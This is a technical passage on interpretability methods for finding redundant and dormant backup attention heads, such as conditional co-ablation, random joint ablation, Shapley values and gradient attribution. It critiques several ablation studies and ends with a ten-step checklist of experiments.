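Gong and colleagues begin with a primary set, the heads that the researcher already believes produce the behaviour. They then look for other heads whose ablation changes the output more once the primary set has been ablated. In the IOI task, the primary set is the three name movers, so the other 141 heads are candidates.

Take head 10.6, one of the backup name movers. The experimenter runs the same prompts with the model intact, with 10.6 ablated, with the name movers ablated, and with all four heads ablated. Subtracting the logits without 10.6 from the intact logits gives the head's effect in the normal model. Subtracting the logits without all four heads from the logits without the name movers gives its effect when the name movers are missing. Write $z_M$ for the logits when the set $M$ is ablated, $S$ for the primary set and $u$ for the candidate. The score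 is

$$\text{score}(u) = E\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - E\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big) .$$

The function $E$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits:

$$E(v) = \sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_t v_t ,$$

averaged over prompts, where $p_t$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $t$. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability. It is zero if every logit moves by the same amount, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. The experimenter doesn't need to say which answer is correct, because $E$ covers the whole vocabulary.

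Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.5 and ablating a head lowers only that token's logit. A fall of 0.2 gives $E = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.01$. If the fall is 0.4 once the name movers are removed, $E$ is 0.04, so the score is $0.04 - 0.01 = 0.03$. But a head whose effect grows only from 1.0 to 1.1 scores 0.0525, because squaring exaggerates changes in effects that are already large. The score is therefore biased towards heads that were already active, although the method is meant to find dormant ones.

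Gong and colleagues also tried dividing the two values of $E$ instead of subtracting them. The ratio ranked the known backups slightly better, but the improvement wasn't statistically reliable. They kept the difference because the underlying change in logits equals the sum of all the candidate's interactions with the primary set. With three name movers, the sum has seven terms: one for each name mover, one for each pair and one for all three. The method measures only their total, so interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

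### Why a dormant backup can look idle

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to any score calculated from one head's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. They construct a network with a primary set, a backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$, whose logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,\big]\,w .$$

Here $w$ is the change in logits that favours the answer, and $z_{\text{base}}$ is everything else. The value of $q$ is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after we ablate it. Each head has an activation of 1 in the intact run, and ablating the head sets it to 0. The irrelevant head's activation, $a_n$, doesn't appear in the formula.

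When $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is, so ablating $b$ changes nothing, and neither does ablating $n$. The gradient with respect to $a_b$ is $(1-q)w = 0$, the same as the gradient with respect to $a_n$. All three measurements are identical for the two heads. When $q = 0$, the bracket equals $a_b$, so ablating $b$ removes all of $w$, while ablating $n$ still changes nothing.

The proof does not rule out other evidence from the intact model, such as a head's weights, its attention pattern, or whether its activity rises and falls with that of the name movers. Real backup heads are also only partly dormant, so a single ablation may detect a weak effect.

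### The backup name movers under the new test

Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the three name movers on prompts from a single IOI template. The table shows what each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference between the two names. These contributions don't add up to the whole model's logit difference because MLPs and the embedding also contribute.

| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact | Name movers ablated |
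|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The ablation removed 2.52 logits of direct effect, but the model's margin fell by only 0.28. The backups' contribution nearly tripled. Head 10.6's, for example, rose from 0.07 to 0.21. The total contribution of the other 133 heads shifted slightly more than that of the backups, probably in part because copy suppression weakened, since this group includes both negative name movers. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

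Gong and colleagues tested how well the score finds the backups using the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of the four intact-model scores in the main comparison. Using only each head's effect after the name movers were ablated gave 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from subtracting the effect each head had before that ablation.

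The gap is smaller against other intact-model measures. When Gong and colleagues replaced heads with their mean output instead of zero, ordinary single ablation reached an AUC of 0.753, while their method reached 0.974. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers gave 0.93 without removing any heads. Ranking them by their attention to the correct name gave 0.96, though this requires knowing that the task involves copying a name. Despite the method's high AUC, only four of the eight known backups were among its top eight heads, and about six were among its top twenty.

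Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by ablating the name movers, so their list could favour any method that also ablates them. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled another list from the intact model alone, choosing heads that attend to the correct name and tend to copy what they attend to but contribute little to the answer. Three of the five heads on this list were known backups. Conditional co-ablation identified the five heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

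Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three heads would make the same candidates look important, simply by disturbing the model. They searched 5,000 random triples for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, change in the output and depth. With these triples as the primary set, the average AUC was 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. With the true name movers, holding the normalisation factors at their values from the intact model raised the AUC to 0.983, so repair through normalisation doesn't explain the result.

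They then tested whether the recovered heads' responses affect the answer. With the name movers ablated, they froze the method's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, to about 1.4. Freezing the eight known backups lowered it by 0.57, and freezing random sets of eight lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a large spread. Freezing the known backups removes the 1.11 logits they had gained, but the logit difference falls by only about half as much, so other components seem to compensate for the backups too.

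A large loss from freezing doesn't prove that the frozen heads are backups. Freezing the eight heads ranked highest by the best intact-model score caused a loss of 1.36 logits, although none of them was a known backup. Some may have been suppression heads. Freezing those can also cause a loss, because they keep lowering the "Mary" logit at full strength after the name movers are removed.

The method is less clearly useful beyond these backups. Gong and colleagues ran 12 tests with four kinds of primary set (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads). In each, they froze the other heads one at a time to measure how much repair each provided, using different prompts from those that produced the scores. The rank correlation between score and measured repair was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.123, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.047 to 0.201. That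 is too weak to reliably identify the head that provides the most repair.

In eight other language models, they used the method to choose induction heads to add to an incomplete circuit. The chosen heads worked better than random ones in all eight models, but better than the next strongest induction heads in only five.

### Why some backups seem not to respond

The backups' strong response seems to conflict with Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that ablating three of them did almost the same damage with or without the name movers. Part of the explanation is again that a head's direct contribution differs from the damage caused by removing it. In Gong and colleagues' data, the average backup's direct contribution rose by 0.14 logits, while the damage from ablating it rose by only 0.056, from 0.046 to 0.102. If three of the eight backups didn't respond at all, an average increase of only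 0.09 in the other five would be enough to produce the 0.056 average across all eight.

The score also measures changes across the whole vocabulary. For each backup, less than 1% of the effect, as measured by $E$, lay along the direction that separates the two names. A head can therefore rank highly even when removing the name movers barely changes how much ablating that head reduces the lead of "Mary" over "John". Among the method's top eight heads, for example, the average reduction from ablating one of them rose only from 0.112 to 0.136 logits after the name movers were removed.

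The studies also differed in the values they used to replace the heads' outputs. Gong and colleagues used zeros, which remove everything a head writes, including the part that is the same on every prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the head's output on a prompt with three unrelated names, which keeps whatever the head writes for any prompt of that form. Gong and colleagues tried four replacement values and found AUCs between 0.941 and 0.974, so the ranking as a whole doesn't depend on using zeros. But an AUC doesn't show how much any particular head responded. Settling the question would take an experiment that measures each head's direct effect and its damage on the same prompts, with both kinds of replacement.

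### Ablating random groups

Conditional co-ablation can't begin without a primary set. An alternative is to remove many heads at random and see which ones tend to be missing when performance is poor. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, did this with four video transformers, which recognise objects and actions in short clips. Each has 384 heads. In each of 3,000 trials, they chose 25% of the heads, replaced their outputs with averages, and recorded the drop in accuracy $D$. A head's importance is the average drop over the $N_h$ trials that removed it:

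$$I(h) = \frac{1}{N_h} \sum_{n\,:\,h \in S_n} D(S_n) ,$$

where $S_n$ is the set removed in trial $n$. Each head is missing from about 750 trials.

Suppose either of two heads is enough for a task, so removing one alone does no damage. When a trial removes one of them, it also removes the other about 25% of the time, so each has an importance of about 0.25 on a scale where complete failure is 1. An irrelevant head has an importance of about 0.06, the probability that a trial removes both heads in the pair, so the pair stands out clearly. If any one of three heads is enough, the figures fall to about 0.06 for those three and 0.015 for an irrelevant head. With ten such heads, nearly every trial would leave at least one in place, and the method would find none of them.

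In one of the models, V-JEPA, removing the top quarter of heads by this ranking lowered action-recognition accuracy by 34.3 percentage points, while removing the bottom quarter raised it by 3.9 points. However, Yang and colleagues trained a new classifier on the model's output after each ablation, so their scores show whether the information was still available to a classifier that could adapt, not whether a completely frozen system would still give the right answer.

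Even scores averaged over thousands of groups don't predict the effect of removing a particular group. Yang and colleagues found that removing heads that attend over short distances in space and time did more damage than removing the same number of top-ranked heads. They suggest that these heads pass information across a video in short steps from layer to layer, which would make the set more important than you would expect from its members' scores.

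### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, average over groups of every size. Imagine starting with all the heads ablated and restoring them one at a time in random order. A head's Shapley value is the average amount by which the score rises when that head returns. For $n$ heads it is

$$\phi_h = \sum_{C \not\ni h} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\,Y(C \cup \{h\}) - Y(C)\,\big] ,$$

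where $C$ is the set of heads already restored and $Y(C)$ is the score with only those heads running.

In the two-head backup network, the main head supplies 1 and the backup makes up 70% of any shortfall. If the main head is restored first, it adds 1 and the backup adds nothing. If the backup is restored first, it adds 0.7 and the main head adds 0.3. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.65 for the main head and 0.35 for the backup, so the backup has a positive value even though removing it from the intact network does no damage. But Shapley values don't distinguish substitutes from successive steps, because each head has a value of 0.5 both in the ceiling network, where either head is enough, and in the product network, where both are needed.

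*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared Shapley values with single-component effects on simulated data where the true interactions between genes were known. The Shapley ranking correlated at 0.789 with the true ranking, compared with 0.412 for the single-component ranking. Kendiukhov cautions that the simulation was built on the study's own theoretical assumptions, so the result is more a check of the theory's consistency than evidence about trained models.

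### Gradients and logic gates

Attribution patching (AtP) estimates the effect of ablating every head at once by multiplying each head's output by the gradient with respect to that output, much like the score that Michel and colleagues used for pruning. AtP can fail when a later layer cancels what a head does. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later layer to subtract 0.9, the total gradient is only 0.1.

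AtP\* corrects for this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through everything that layer adds to the stream. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that cancels the head's effect gives a gradient of 1. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and the other ten passes give 0.1 each. The total is 2, and dividing by 11 (the passes that don't block the head itself) gives 0.18, nearly twice the uncorrected estimate. A second correction in AtP\* deals with attention weights so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients nearly vanish.

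GradDrop can expose an effect that another layer cancels, but not a completely dormant head, which has no gradient to uncover. In Gong and colleagues' main comparison, it was the best score computed on the intact model, with an AUC of 0.665. When they calculated it before and after removing the name movers and ranked heads by the difference, the AUC rose to 0.938, almost the same as with full ablations. Comparing the two states therefore matters more than how the effects are measured.

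Chen and colleagues (2025) search for AND, OR and ADDER gates by combining noising with denoising. According to Gong and colleagues, this recovers redundant paths that standard circuit searches miss. Both procedures are needed because, as in the ceiling and product networks, only denoising finds the heads of an OR gate and only noising finds those of an AND gate. Either procedure finds the heads of an ADDER gate, where the contributions add up.

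This works when both heads are already supplying the answer, but it can miss a dormant backup. In the backup network, the second head outputs 0 when the network is intact. Noising it does nothing, because the main head supplies the whole answer. Denoising it also does nothing, because that only pastes in a 0. The second head's contribution appears only if the experimenter removes the main head and lets the second one respond, as conditional co-ablation does.

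### Optimal ablation and the cost of each method

All of these methods except the purely gradient-based ones leave open what should replace a missing head. Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses the constant vector $a$ that does the least harm on average:

$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} = \min_a \, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x;\, h \leftarrow a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x)\big] ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x;\, h \leftarrow a)$ is the loss on prompt $x$ when $a$ replaces the head's output. This reduces spoofing but can't reveal a backup, because a gentler replacement only makes the measured damage smaller. A researcher can combine it with joint or conditional ablation, but would have to search for the constants again for each group, since the best replacement for one head may depend on which others are missing.

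| Method | Cost | Main weakness for finding redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | 283 runs over the prompts for 141 candidates, besides the intact run | Needs a primary set |
| Random joint ablation | 3,000 trials for 384 heads in the video study | Misses large groups of substitutes |
| Shapley values | $2^{144}$ combinations for an exact answer in GPT-2 small, so researchers use samples | Same value for substitutes and successive steps |
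| AtP\* with GradDrop | 12 forward and 12 backward passes in GPT-2 small | Misses dormant heads |
| Noising and denoising | Two runs per head | Misses backups that write nothing in the intact run |
| Optimal ablation | A search for the best constant for each head or group | Doesn't identify which heads to remove together |

Conditional co-ablation is practical even for fairly large models. Using 48 prompts and a single GPU, Gong and colleagues scored every head in GPT-2 small in about 6 seconds and every head in Llama 3.1 8B in 6 minutes.

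### When removing the suspected heads changes nothing

When ablating a head has no effect, redundancy is an attractive explanation because it lets a researcher keep believing that the head matters. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied whether image models read the text that hospitals print in the corner of chest X-rays. A classifier that relies on this text could learn to identify which hospital took the image instead of learning to detect disease.

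In a 144-head model trained on everyday photographs, they found that head L8H10 attended to the top-left corner more than twice as much as to the centre in 123 of 200 X-rays. When they painted over the corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% in those images and didn't change in the others. They then zeroed the head in a model trained to diagnose X-rays, and the diagnosis changed in 10 images, or 5%. If the head had been supplying information about text in the corner, the changes should have been concentrated in the 123 images where it attended there. But they were about as common in those images (4.9%) as in the others (5.2%).

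Zeroing two more heads raised the share of changed diagnoses to 10%, and the changes were again not concentrated in the affected images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many components carry the text signal and that three heads are too few to remove it. That is possible, but the result is at least as consistent with their having chosen the wrong heads. They selected the additional heads because their attention was narrowly focused, not because they attended to the text. They also identified all three heads in the photograph model but ablated them in a different, fine-tuned model. L8H10 kept its attention pattern when they fine-tuned the photograph model themselves, but they didn't check that it had done so in the classifier they ablated.

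The experiment also lacked two simple comparisons. Removing three random heads would show whether a 10% change is unusual. Painting over the text and rerunning the classifier would show whether its diagnoses depend on the text. If the diagnoses didn't change, there would be no text-based shortcut in the output for ablation to remove. Muhumuza and Kalenzi used the painted images only to measure attention.

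Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, provide the missing kind of evidence for an effect that really is spread out. They studied Laya, a 448-head model that answers multiple-choice questions. Each option has a name, a description, and a marker token that the model uses to calculate the option's score. When they attached the names to the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version chose the option with the right name, and therefore the wrong description, on 66.9% of 320 questions. Mean-ablating a single head lowered this rate by at most 8.8 percentage points.

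They then prevented every head in layers 14 to 17 from attending from an option's marker to its name. The rate fell to 16.2%, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 90%. Stopping the markers from attending to the question, the main text or the other options had little effect. The model therefore relied on reading the names, but not on any single head to do so. The table gives results for two types of question they had not used to choose the heads. Before any ablation, the model followed the name on 75.0% of these, and its accuracy on ordinary questions of all types was 90.3%.

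| Intervention | Follows the name (%) | Same number of random heads (%) | Accuracy on ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the top 10 heads | 66.9 | 73.6 | 87.5 |
| Ablate the top 20 heads | 65.0 | 72.5 | 87.2 |
| Ablate the top 40 heads | 40.6 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Ablate the top 80 heads | 29.4 | 66.8 | 41.9 |
| Block attention from markers to names in layers 14–17 | 19.4 | – | 90.0 |

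Ablating more heads eventually reduces the shortcut too, but it also removes whatever else those heads do, so blocking one kind of attention is more selective. Khan and colleagues also found no correlation between how much a head attended to the names and how much its ablation mattered (0.01 across the 448 heads). The X-ray study chose its heads by their attention, so they may not be the heads whose ablation matters most.

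Khan and colleagues trained one of their models on examples with shuffled names, after which it followed the name on only about 11% of questions. When they stopped the markers from attending to the descriptions, the rate rose above 50%. This conditional test showed that the model could still use the names, but that the descriptions normally outweighed them.

Kendiukhov used the attention weights of Geneformer, a 324-head model of gene activity in cells, to predict which genes would respond when researchers suppressed another gene. Kendiukhov ranked the heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links, then ablated up to 50 of the highest-ranked ones. The predictions' AUC hardly moved from 0.704. Removing 20 random heads instead lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop.

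Kendiukhov confirmed that the ablations changed the model's internal states and attributed the null result to redundancy spread across the network. But other results suggest a simpler explanation. Ablating all the heads of layer 14, or the MLP of layer 15, left the score at exactly its baseline of 0.704, which is also the score from the attention weights of layer 13. If the study took its predictions from that layer, ablating later layers could not have changed them, however important those layers were to the model's final output. Ablating random heads would then do more harm because some of them come before layer 13. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control to show that its methods can recover known causal links between genes.

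### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first, because each can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Establish that the model shows the behaviour and depends on the suspected cue. Change the cue in the input and see whether the output changes.
2. Make sure that the ablation can affect the measurement. The head must come before the point where the experimenter reads the result, the score must have room to fall, and the code must change that head alone. Include an ablation that is already known to do damage.
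3. Choose the head on one set of prompts and test it on another, in the same trained model.
4. Measure the head's direct effect in the intact run, then ablate it with at least two replacement values. Report how much the damage varies between prompts, not only the average.
5. Repeat the ablation with random heads of similar depth and output size, and measure the damage to an unrelated task. Without these comparisons, general disruption can look like a specific role.
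6. Denoise the head, which can reveal a contribution that other active heads hide.
7. If the damage is smaller than the direct effect removed, measure how later heads, MLPs and the normalisation respond.
8. Ablate the head, then scan the others for effects that grow in its absence. Repeat the scan after removing unrelated heads that do similar damage.
9. Test the suspected backups on new prompts. Compare the joint damage with the sum of the separate damages, and freeze the backups at their intact outputs to see whether the answer depends on their response.
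10. If the claim is that no network could do the task without such a head, remove it and retrain.
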